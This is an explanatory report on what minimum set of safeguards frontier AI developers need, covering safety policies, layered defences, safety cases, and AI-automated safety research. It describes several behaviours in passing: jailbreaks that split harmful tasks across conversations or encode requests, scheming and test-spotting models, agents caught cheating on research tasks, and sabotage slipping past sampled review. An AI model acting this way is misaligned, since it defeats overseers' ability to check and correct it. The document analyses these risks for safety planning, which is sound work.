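Some of Anthropic's own column also draws on goals that the company calls "not hard commitments". The firmest parts are procedural. For example, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. It must also show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees and protect staff who report breaches of the policy. Cyberattacks still have no threshold in either column.

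### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which later coverage lists as SpaceX. The commitments are voluntary. They cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House was considering making them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

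Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also set January dates for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

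The layers of checking complement each other. A safety team can stop a problem while work is under way, an auditor can find what the team missed or chose not to report, and a board can overrule managers who are in a hurry. Going from signature to standards in four months is also very fast compared with the laws described earlier.

However, the auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they will have no agreed minimum to audit against. Companies will also hire the auditors who check them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary may prove unfair, but it will be hard to judge until the January standards set out what the controls have to achieve.

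### What experts favoured in 2024

The plans by Hobbhahn, Bowman and Clymer are each mostly one person's opinion. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues invited 303 experts to rate 27 measures, and 76 replied. About 41% of respondents worked in academia, 39% in non-profit organisations and only 8% in industry. Their specialities included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination.

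The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and bias. They could also mark a measure as not feasible, and they picked the ten they thought would work best together. The table lists the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues singled out as priorities. Each range shows the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

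| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Outside audit of a model before release | 62–87% |
| Governance focused on risk, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of a model | 51–84% |
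| Limits set by a third party that trigger an immediate halt | 51–78% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts put outside audits in their top ten, though they worried about the lack of standard methods and whether auditors would be independent. Several compared incident reporting to aviation's system and wanted it to include near misses, although one warned that too many reports could overwhelm the people reading them.

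At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible, but we can infer little from this about timing. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. In effect, they asked which safeguards would be good to have after the slow work of passing laws, implementing the measures and setting up oversight was done.

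The survey also reflects opinion from a time when the leading models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Loss of control was not among the four risks, and none of the 27 measures was specifically about monitoring a company's own AI agents. Advanced information security received mixed ratings, perhaps because stealing model weights has little to do with bias or elections.

### Where the sets agree and conflict

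| Set | Protection of weights | Monitoring of internal use | Incident reporting | Outside assessment | Threat left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | SL4 or higher | Agents' reasoning and actions | Only if reasoning becomes unreadable | Experts review plans | Misuse by customers |
| Bowman | Most state attackers, later the best | Outputs and usage | Demonstrations of new risks | Trusted bodies judge safety cases | Early theft by a top state |
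| Clymer | Research towards stopping top states | Logs of agents' actions | Published evidence of misalignment | Government agencies test security | Disasters short of a takeover |
| Clymer and colleagues | Well-resourced attackers | Agents' use of computers | Prompt reports to government | Possibly government tests | Misuse of released models |
| Anthropic alone | ASL-3, plus research | Logs of important development work | Regular risk reports | Review of heavily redacted reports | Cyberattacks, theft by states |
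| White House Accord | Unclear until January | Internal safety teams | Unclear until January | Auditors hired by the companies | Unclear until January |
| Uuk and colleagues | Mixed ratings | Not asked | Highest agreement | High agreement | Loss of control |

Every researcher's plan includes protecting model weights and monitoring inside the company, because filters on public products do not cover theft or internal use. Outside assessment is nearly as common, but it ranges from a friendly expert reading a plan to a government agency trying to break in. True incident reporting is rarer. Clymer and colleagues explicitly ask for it, while Anthropic's regular reports could disclose an event months after it happens.

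The most obvious conflict is over speed. Bowman and Clymer both want a careful company to stay near the frontier, and Hobbhahn accepts that the company in his plan will hardly wait. Many of the surveyed experts wanted limits that would halt development immediately. A company cannot make keeping up its priority and also promise to stop whenever a third party's limit requires it. Bowman tried to reconcile the two by making the race subject to safety rules that could be very demanding, but Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause, which was the most important rule for this purpose.

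The proposals also differ on how far to trust AI with safety work. Hobbhahn, Bowman and Clymer all count on AI to do most of the research that makes later systems safe, and Clymer's plan can end with human researchers retiring. But Clymer and colleagues say that people must understand the safety-critical details themselves and should not rely on AI to assess the evidence unless there is a compelling reason to trust it. Having AI do the research and people check it can reconcile these positions for a while, but this becomes harder as the research gets faster.

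Security and outside scrutiny conflict. Every auditor with access to a company's models is another person a foreign spy could bribe, while strict secrecy makes it harder for staff to notice that something is wrong. Anthropic traded some scrutiny for security in July 2026. It had promised to show its unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and it reduced that to a minimum of 200 people.

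In the table, the plans written by people worried about loss of control mostly neglect what customers might do with a model, while the survey mostly neglects loss of control. Hobbhahn could leave customers out because he pictured the most advanced models being kept from the public, but frontier developers were still releasing new models to the public in November 2026. Cyberattack, the most developed dangerous capability, gets surprisingly little attention. Bowman's goal of strengthening critical infrastructure comes closest to addressing it.

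None of the proposed minimum sets of safeguards does much about a developer that ignores it. Clymer does want Magma to share its safety research and push for regulation, but a company cannot make a rival accept the research or the regulation.

### What governments could add

A commenter on Hobbhahn's post objected more broadly that the plan assumes governments will not react in time, and so leaves out work that could make them more likely to react, or make their reaction more useful. The commenter thought the assumption plausible but far from certain, because governments sometimes change course abruptly, as when the United States passed the Patriot Act within weeks of the September 2001 attacks.

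Hobbhahn rules out major new laws, but his plan still depends on government. He pictures the leading AI project under the protection of the US government and military. Without that protection, a company might not meet his security condition.

The commenter's alternative starts with persuading officials. Researchers would demonstrate dangerous AI abilities to them, and people chosen and trained for the job would explain misalignment to senior policymakers. Companies would agree on what to do if one of them pulled far ahead, such as merging with the leader or jointly asking the government to step in. Others would prepare detailed proposals for a state-run AI project and develop methods for checking that companies and countries keep to an agreement.

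That is a programme for getting governments involved. What they should then do at a minimum can be pieced together from the other proposals:

- **A duty to report.** Developers would have to disclose serious incidents, as California's SB 53 already requires, and dangerous new abilities, including those of models they have not released.
- **A view inside.** Clymer and colleagues suggest continuous testing of models in internal use, or interviews with technical staff.
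- **An independent judge.** Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Countries would need similar standards of evidence, or companies would favour the most lenient.
- **Power to intervene.** Clymer and colleagues think governments may need new legal powers to act quickly when safety clearly requires it.
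- **Help with security.** Clymer reports experts' advice that intelligence agencies should test companies' defences, because they have long experience of breaking into companies and know methods that the public does not.

Unlike the company plans, this set could bind a careless developer, at least within one country. It also needs officials who understand the technology, and the experts surveyed were told to assume that officials would. The power to intervene would probably need new legislation, but someone could draft the bill now in case politicians suddenly wanted one.

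## How can one tell whether a smaller set of measures is enough?

Hobbhahn admitted that he had not shown that the safeguards in his plan would fail independently. This matters because the protection a set provides depends on how likely its measures are to fail together, as well as on how good each one is.

### How layers combine

Suppose a company protects a chatbot with three layers: training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, a filter on users' questions and a filter on the answers. Each layer stops 90% of attempts to get dangerous help. If the layers fail independently, the share of attempts that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

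Now suppose that one weakness, such as writing requests in a code that none of the layers recognises, defeats all three in 5% of attempts. At least 5% then get through, however good the layers are otherwise. In general, if a shared weakness is at work in a fraction *c* of attempts, and each of *n* layers misses a fraction *q* of the rest, the share that gets through is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ.

With these numbers, 5.1% of attempts get past all three layers, about 50 times the figure for independent layers. A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce this only to 5.01%. A fourth layer that stopped half of all attempts but did not share the weakness would reduce it to about 2.5%. A company can therefore gain more from a mediocre safeguard of a new kind than from an excellent one of a kind it already has.

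Testing each layer separately would hide the problem. Each layer misses 14.5% of attempts, so a company that multiplied the three figures together would expect 0.3% to get through, a seventeenth of the true 5%. To measure the true share, the company has to attack all the layers at once. Even then, the 5% holds only while few people know about the weakness, because most attackers will use the code once somebody publishes it.

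Bengio and colleagues recommend layering safeguards, which engineers call defence in depth, and compare it to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against an infection. Some of their layers are outside the model, such as controls on the materials needed for a biological attack. These outer layers are especially useful because a trick that gets past a model's filter will not work on a laboratory supplier.

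But they report that attackers still often get past the safeguards on leading models. One public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. Some attackers split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations, which can defeat every layer that judges one conversation at a time. There is little evidence on how well safeguards work in everyday use, so a company cannot look up its own value of *c*.

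The same problem affects the training meant to make models behave well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they always coincide.

Dung and Mai then judged how well seven real or proposed techniques would work under seven difficult conditions, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. Three of the techniques take few extra resources to add to existing training: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. All three are vulnerable to the same five of the seven conditions.

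Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, and in representation engineering, researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Using both looks promising in theory, but Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general model that had been trained through debate.

The comparison is exploratory and rests on theoretical judgement, so its exact count of shared weaknesses deserves little weight. The explanation for the overlap is more persuasive. The techniques that need few extra resources all rely on the standard way of training models, so they are quick to add but also fail in the same ways. Choosing a minimum set by speed alone will therefore tend to produce a set of measures with the same weaknesses.

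### Measures that need each other

Layered measures guard the same route to a disaster, but other measures guard different routes, and an attacker can choose between them. Misuse filters do not stop someone who has stolen the model's weights, and strong security for the weights does not stop someone who can get the same help from the public chatbot. Such measures are complements, meaning that each is worth little without the other.

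Suppose a well-funded group has a 0.1% chance of getting past the filters and a 20% chance of stealing the weights, so it will try theft. Making the filters ten times better leaves its chance of success at 20%, while security that cuts the chance of theft to 1% removes nearly all of the risk from this group. Filters alone still have some value because they stop the many people who could never steal a model, but a company that worries about capable attackers needs both filters and strong security.

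Measures inside a company can also be complements. A monitor that detects an AI agent misbehaving at night does little good if nobody on duty has the authority to stop the agent. Experts in the 2024 survey mostly rated measures one at a time, which cannot reveal such pairs, although they were also asked to pick the ten measures that would work best together.

### Choosing a set under a deadline

In an invented example, a company has ten engineers and expects a dangerous model in 12 months. Without safeguards, the chance of a disaster would be 10% a year from then on. The company is considering five measures, each of which does nothing until it is finished.

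| Measure | Engineers needed | Lead time in months | Cut in yearly risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting customers | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Incident reporting | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Misuse filters | 4 | 9 | 1 alone |
| Security for the weights | 5 | 11 | 1 alone, 6 together with filters |
| Isolated data centre | 1 (builders do the rest) | 30 | 2 |

One plan is to start the quickest measures first and add the next whenever enough engineers are free. Vetting and incident reporting take up all ten engineers in the first month. Work on the filters starts in month 2 and ends in month 10. The security team cannot start until incident reporting is finished, so it works from month 7 to month 17 and misses the deadline by five months. At the deadline the company has vetting, incident reporting and filters, and its yearly risk is 7.5%.

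The company could instead start by putting five engineers on security and one on the data centre. The other four set up vetting in the first month and then build the filters, finishing in month 10. Security is ready in month 11. At the deadline the company has vetting, filters and security, and its yearly risk is 3.5%.

If incident reporting takes the next six months, the same four measures will be complete under both plans by the end of month 17. But in the five months after the deadline, the company that started with the quickest measures runs more than twice the risk.

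The worse plan looks better for much of the year. After six months it has delivered two measures and the other plan only one, so a manager who counts finished projects could easily prefer it. It would also be the better plan if the danger arrived in month 7, since incident reporting would already be working. It makes sense to put quick measures first when they don't delay anything more important, as both plans do with vetting.

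The data centre may still be worth including even though it will miss the deadline by 18 months, because the deadline is only a forecast. Suppose that the median time until the danger arrives is 12 months and that the monthly chance of it arriving is constant, as in the earlier example. If work starts now, the chance that the data centre will be ready first is 2^(−30/12), or about 18%. If the company waits until month 12 to start, the chance falls to about 9%. The data centre would also protect later models, which will probably be more dangerous and more attractive to thieves.

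The company can reasonably assign one of its ten engineers to the data centre from the start. If the work needed five, it would delay either the filters or the security, and the company would be right to postpone the data centre. Many slow projects have a small first stage, such as choosing a site or agreeing requirements with a chip manufacturer, which a company can begin without giving up much else.

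The example is much easier than a real decision. Five measures make only 32 possible sets, and the table gives the effect of each measure. The 27 measures in the expert survey make about 134 million sets, and nobody has measured how much most of those measures reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A company could still use the method by writing down its guesses and checking whether different guesses would change its choice. In the example, the second plan has the lower risk at the deadline as long as filters and security together cut the yearly risk by more than 2 points.

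### How safeguards lose value

A set of measures that is sufficient at first may become insufficient as attackers learn and models improve. The combined protection from several layers can deteriorate faster than any single layer. Suppose that three independent layers each miss 10% of attempts, and that this share doubles with every new generation of models. After three generations, each layer misses 80% of attempts, and the share that gets past all three has risen from 0.1% to 51%.

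These numbers are also invented, and not all real safeguards deteriorate. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025), the institute's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one generation of models but several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The need for several hours of expert work will deter a casual user far more than it will deter a state or a determined terrorist group.

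Whether a safeguard improves or deteriorates over time depends partly on what it relies on. A company can retrain a filter whenever someone finds a way around it. Monitoring that reads a model's reasoning depends on a property of the model itself, which the next model may not have. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several such properties are weakening, including how reliably visible reasoning reflects what models do. Companies that rely on readable reasoning, as in Hobbhahn's plan, may therefore need to turn to his fallback, control, sooner than he hoped. A physical limit on how fast data can leave a building should last longer, because a more capable model does not make the connection faster, though managers may be tempted to raise the limit.

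Written policies go out of date too. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, points out that OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, when GPT-4 was its latest public model. Within about a year, tests of its newer models had found signs of scheming, which the framework did not cover.

A minimum set therefore needs people to maintain it. The better plan in the example keeps all ten engineers building until the end of month 10. If attackers find a hole in the new filters in month 11, only the four engineers who just finished them are free to repair it, and starting another project immediately would leave even fewer.

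### How much proof is enough?

The strictest standard is a high-assurance safety case, which outsiders can check and which shows that the risk is very low. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in early 2025 that companies are unlikely to meet this standard if AI advances quickly. He set the limit at a 0.25% chance of existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, over a company's lifetime. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of meeting that limit if AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work arrives within four years.

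A safety case for such a system would have to cover theft, insiders using the system to seize power, and scheming. Greenblatt thought that protecting against theft would very likely require SL5 security, and he expected no company to have it within four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.

On scheming, he started with an optimistic situation. Suppose that the model's design, its behaviour and experiments with deliberately misaligned models all looked reassuring. He thought there was about a 15% chance of getting such favourable evidence, and even then he would still put the probability of scheming at around 3%. How much more evidence the company would need follows from the rule for updating odds:

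odds after the evidence = odds before / likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio here is how many times more likely the evidence is if the system is safe than if it is dangerous. A probability of 3% means odds of 3 to 97, or about 0.031, and a probability of 0.25% means odds of about 0.0025. To lower the odds from the first figure to the second, the company would need a ratio of slightly more than 12. Greenblatt asked for 13 to 1.

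That evidence might come from control measures. Greenblatt considered this promising, but he thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a company could not achieve even a tenfold reduction this way while staying competitive. A tenfold reduction would bring 3% down to about 0.3%, still slightly above the limit. The task is much harder without the favourable evidence, because a company that started from a 20% chance of scheming would need a ratio of about 100 to 1.

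These probabilities are one researcher's judgements, and someone with different assumptions could get a very different answer. Moderately more optimistic assumptions do not change the result, though. If the probability of scheming after favourable evidence were a quarter of Greenblatt's figure, the company would still need a ratio of 3 to 1. Loosening the limit to 5% helps more, because the favourable evidence on scheming would then be enough by itself, although Greenblatt thought that a 5% limit would probably still require SL5 security.

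A developer may also be unable to show that a safe model is safe. If a model has an 80% chance of being harmless, the developer's chance of proving it harmless may be lower, because harmless and scheming models may behave the same way in every available test.

Greenblatt did not expect companies to pause when they could not make such a case, and he thought the more responsible ones often shouldn't, because they could use their models to reduce the risk from others. He therefore preferred work that estimates the risk, produces clear evidence of danger or shows which safety techniques work best. This advice also suits minimum sets. No small set is likely to meet a 0.25% limit in a few years, so the answer to whether a set is "enough" will usually be no. Companies can still compare sets by how much risk each one removes for the same staff and time.

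Someone who wants AI development to stop until it is safe could reasonably object that this is giving up too early. A government deciding whether to intervene could use the knowledge that no available set of measures meets a strict standard, even if companies would ignore it.

### Do companies show that their measures suffice?

A company could at least publish its reasons for thinking that its safeguards meet its own standards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI checked whether twelve companies do this. They graded each company's published safety policy on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

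The low totals partly reflect a demanding benchmark, since airlines and power stations have had decades to develop their methods. The criteria about proof are more revealing:

| What the policy should show | Highest score | The other companies |
|---|---|---|
| That safeguards against misuse meet their targets | 25%, shared by six companies | Lower |
| That security measures meet their targets | 50%, Amazon | Eight scored 10% or less |
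| That measures against loss of control meet their targets | 50%, OpenAI | All eleven scored 10% or less |
| That thresholds and safeguards together keep risk acceptable | 50%, Google DeepMind | Six scored 10% or less |

Even the best scores reflect fairly modest achievements. Amazon scored 50% for using mathematical methods to verify some of its security. OpenAI received a 50% score for listing properties that its measures against loss of control should ensure, though Stelling and colleagues considered these properties closer to goals than to measurable targets.

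A company cannot show that its measures reduce risk to an acceptable level if it has not said what level is acceptable. No company defined the risk it would accept in terms of both how bad an outcome would be and how likely it was. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

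Stelling and colleagues acknowledge limits to their study. They graded documents, so a company may have better evidence that it keeps private, or may fail to do what it has written. They checked whether a policy described a process, so a badly designed process could still score well. They also graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, before the rewrite that introduced regular risk reports. Even if a company has better private evidence, outsiders cannot use it to judge whether the company's safeguards are sufficient.

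### Does a minimum become a ceiling?

Critics of minimum sets worry that companies will do only what is on the list, while officials and the public relax because the list is complete. The scores give this worry some support. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, as Anthropic did in the clause that let it lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. If every company may match the least careful one, they could all weaken their safeguards without breaking their own policies.

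The argument for partial measures is that they lower risk now and can be improved later. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some leading developers already use, which makes it hard for a company to call the standard impractical.

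The more a set of measures reduces risk, the more false comfort it takes to cancel the benefit. In the invented example, the better set cut the yearly risk from 10% to 3.5%, so complacency would have to make the company's activities nearly three times as dangerous to undo the gain. The set that came from starting with the quickest measures cut the risk only to 7.5%, so an increase of a third would be enough. The objection is therefore most serious for sets that look impressive but achieve little, such as a long list of quick measures that leaves the weights easy to steal.

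This favours adopting a good minimum set while making clear that it is incomplete. The developer could list the threats the set does not cover and the new models or test results that would make it inadequate. Pistillo proposes building revision into the policies. Companies would write safety cases at fixed milestones in a model's development and use, choose safeguards according to the level of confidence in those cases, and update the policy with what they learn. A weak first safety case would lead to stronger safeguards.

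Revision and copying work best where somebody already knows what good practice looks like. A standard built from existing defences raises weaker companies to the level of stronger ones but does not improve the stronger ones. There is little to copy for loss of control, because the highest score any company received for its measures against it was 30%.

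## Can AI speed up safety work as much as it speeds up AI development?

A model that can do AI research can also do safety research, so models that speed up the development of dangerous capabilities might also speed up work on safeguards. Many safety plans depend on this, including those of Hobbhahn, Bowman and Clymer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that already help to build their successors can help alignment researchers just as much.

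Speeding up safety work as much as AI development would often not be enough, because AI cannot shorten the fixed part of a lead time. Suppose the 24-month project from the earlier example, 8 months of which are fixed, starts 30 months before a dangerous capability is expected. Without AI's help, the safeguard is ready six months early. If AI doubles the speed of both AI development and the other 16 months of safety work, the capability arrives after 15 months, but the safeguard takes 8 + 16/2 = 16 months, so it is a month late.

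To be ready in 15 months, the safety work would have to go 2.3 times as fast. If development went three times as fast, dangerous capabilities would arrive after 10 months, and the safety work would have to go 8 times as fast. If development went 3.75 times as fast, they would arrive after 8 months, and no amount of AI help would be enough.

### Which safety work goes faster

| Safety work | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
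|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Searching code, demonstrating an attack | Confirming, fixing, installing the fix |
| Misuse filters | Writing code, inventing attacks, scoring results | Finding tricks that nobody has thought of |
| Machine-checked proofs | Writing the proof | Deciding what to prove |
| Secure chips | Drafting and simulating designs | Manufacturing, waiting for the next generation |
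| Secure data centres | Plans and paperwork | Construction |
| Laws | Drafting, sorting public comments | Negotiation, votes, grace periods |
| Judging a model's aims | Running many tests | Knowing whether the tests measure its aims |

AI helps most with work that is done on a computer and can be checked with a quick test. For example, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

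Machine-checked proofs suit AI even better, because a small program checks every step and nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof. A company might use such a proof to show that its software never lets data out of a secure network except through an approved link. But a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down, and nobody knows how to state as a theorem that a model has sound aims.

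AI can draft a bill in minutes, but the other steps in passing a law take longer. As AI speeds up work done on computers, a growing share of the total lead time goes to constructing buildings, making chips and passing laws, which is a reason to start on those first.

### Why safety may be harder to speed up

Even safety research done entirely on computers may gain less from AI than other AI research does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because safety is harder to measure. An automated researcher can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that raise a score. That works well for programming, since a model that solves more programming problems is usually a better programmer. But a model that does better on an honesty test may have become more honest or may have learned to spot the test, in which case faster research would only make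 it better at deceiving.

Chan and colleagues offer this as a possibility and also give reasons for optimism. AI agents leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can watch them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Automation could also free researchers to spend more time checking results. However, institutions may not speed up at all, and Chan and colleagues worry that rapid progress could push officials into making hasty rules.

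They propose 14 measures that would help to show whether AI speeds up safety work as much as AI development. Companies could start fairly easily with two of them, comparing how quickly their models improve at safety research and at capabilities research, and asking staff on both kinds of team how much AI speeds them up. However, the comparison would need more tests of safety research, since most existing tests cover software engineering, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Randomised trials comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams would give better evidence but need much more work.

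Several other measures concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Companies would track the hours researchers spend reviewing AI output, the share of it found to be defective, and any attempts by AI systems to subvert the research. They could also instruct a model to sabotage an experiment and see whether their monitoring catches the sabotage.

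### Finding software flaws and fixing them

Software repair is the best-documented test of whether AI speeds up a whole safeguard or only part of it, because public records cover the flaws people find and many of the fixes.

The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker listed slightly fewer, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI, but records have also grown because more organisations are now allowed to issue the official identifiers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard.

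Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws. Because that share has stayed steady, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited ones, about 1,400 instead of about 670. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google likewise found that the number of exploitations had almost doubled.

Fixing software flaws can get much faster, as it has at Microsoft. The company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credits language models with finding so many. It fixed another 1,093 in November, up from an average of about 100 a month a year earlier (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Microsoft owns the code and pays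 the people who repair it, but its customers still have to install the fixes, and security experts warn that such large batches strain customers' staff.

Open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain, has fared worse. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives outside organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes the running totals on a dashboard, which stood as follows on 2 November:

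| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to projects, many without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, reached a harsher verdict from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. He counted 217 flaws marked fixed, 4,866 more reported to maintainers, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws since September but recorded only 15 more fixes.

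The figure of 15 is misleading. Anthropic's dashboard also counts patches that maintainers released without replying to the report, and that total rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some commercial interest in the comparison.

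Even on Anthropic's figures, though, patching lags far behind reporting. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), the company had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May and knew of 97 patches. From then until November, projects received about 650 reports a month and patched about 100, so the number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if no new reports arrived, although some reports are duplicates or mistakes that need no patch.

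### Why fixing fell behind

After a model finds a possible software flaw, someone has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is and report it. A maintainer then has to write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and users have to install it. AI made finding possible flaws much faster, so a backlog built up at the review stage. In October Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws and said it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

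Anthropic responded with a service that lets projects request scans and sort through the results themselves. This gets reports out faster but moves the work to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, Poireault reports.

Maintainers also can't rely on the model to tell them what to fix first. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

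AI can write repairs too, but people still have to check them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two 2026 models to patch six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely produced a complete repair. They often blocked some routes of attack and missed others, or wrote code that passed the tests without removing the cause. The results may understate what AI can do now, because the researchers chose hard cases and sometimes gave the models incomplete or wrong information, and because newer models have since come out.

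How far this applies to other safeguards depends on who has to act. Like Microsoft, a developer that finds a hole in its own chatbot filter can repair it without asking anyone. Protecting hospitals and water companies from AI-assisted hackers is more like the open-source case, because thousands of separate organisations have to act. This makes it harder to build defences in the months before a capability spreads, since finding the weak points is only the first step.

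The backlog is weaker evidence about alignment research. A software flaw is fairly easy to confirm, because an expert can run the attack and see whether it works. It may be hard to tell whether a model is misaligned, or whether a repair has fixed it.

### Automated alignment research in 2026

In Anthropic's first large experiment, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Two human researchers found methods that closed 23% of the performance gap between the two models after seven days. The AI agents' methods closed 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But these tests used small models, and the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the best method on one of its own products, The Decoder reported.

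Anthropic ran a broader experiment in August. Claude worked on ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time, by reading the literature, proposing a method, training a small model and testing the result. It closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On deception it closed 85% on average, compared with 20% for six experienced researchers. The comparison favours Claude, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Still, Claude's best methods also worked on tests it had not seen and on larger models.

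This time the results held up better on a real product. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

These experiments suggest that AI can speed up alignment research considerably where a good test exists. Anthropic limits its conclusion to "well-characterized failures", and some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have written a test. The company also did not check whether the improvements would persist after heavy training on other tasks. Claude mostly refined known methods, and 98% of its proposals for reducing sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) used a single published technique.

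An alignment researcher's essay, *Alignment is not solved*, argues that automating the engineering may help a great deal even if AI never acquires good judgement about which ideas to pursue, because human researchers would get far more done. The models could try many ideas, including bad ones, and then repeat the most interesting experiments until people were confident in the results.

### Trusting research by a model that may be misaligned

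A misaligned model might deliberately do safety research badly. In the August experiment, a monitor, itself a Claude model, found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work (2.4%). Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that the monitor had caught most of the cheating, because these agents' misbehaviour still tends to appear in their written reasoning, but warned that future models' misbehaviour might not appear there.

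Cheating for a higher score is also easier to notice than sabotage by a model that does honest work almost all the time. Suppose AI agents produce 5,000 results and people check a random 10% of them. If five of the results are sabotaged, the sample has a 41% chance of including at least one. If only one is sabotaged, the chance is 10%. In either case, the person checking a sabotaged result still has to recognise the sabotage.

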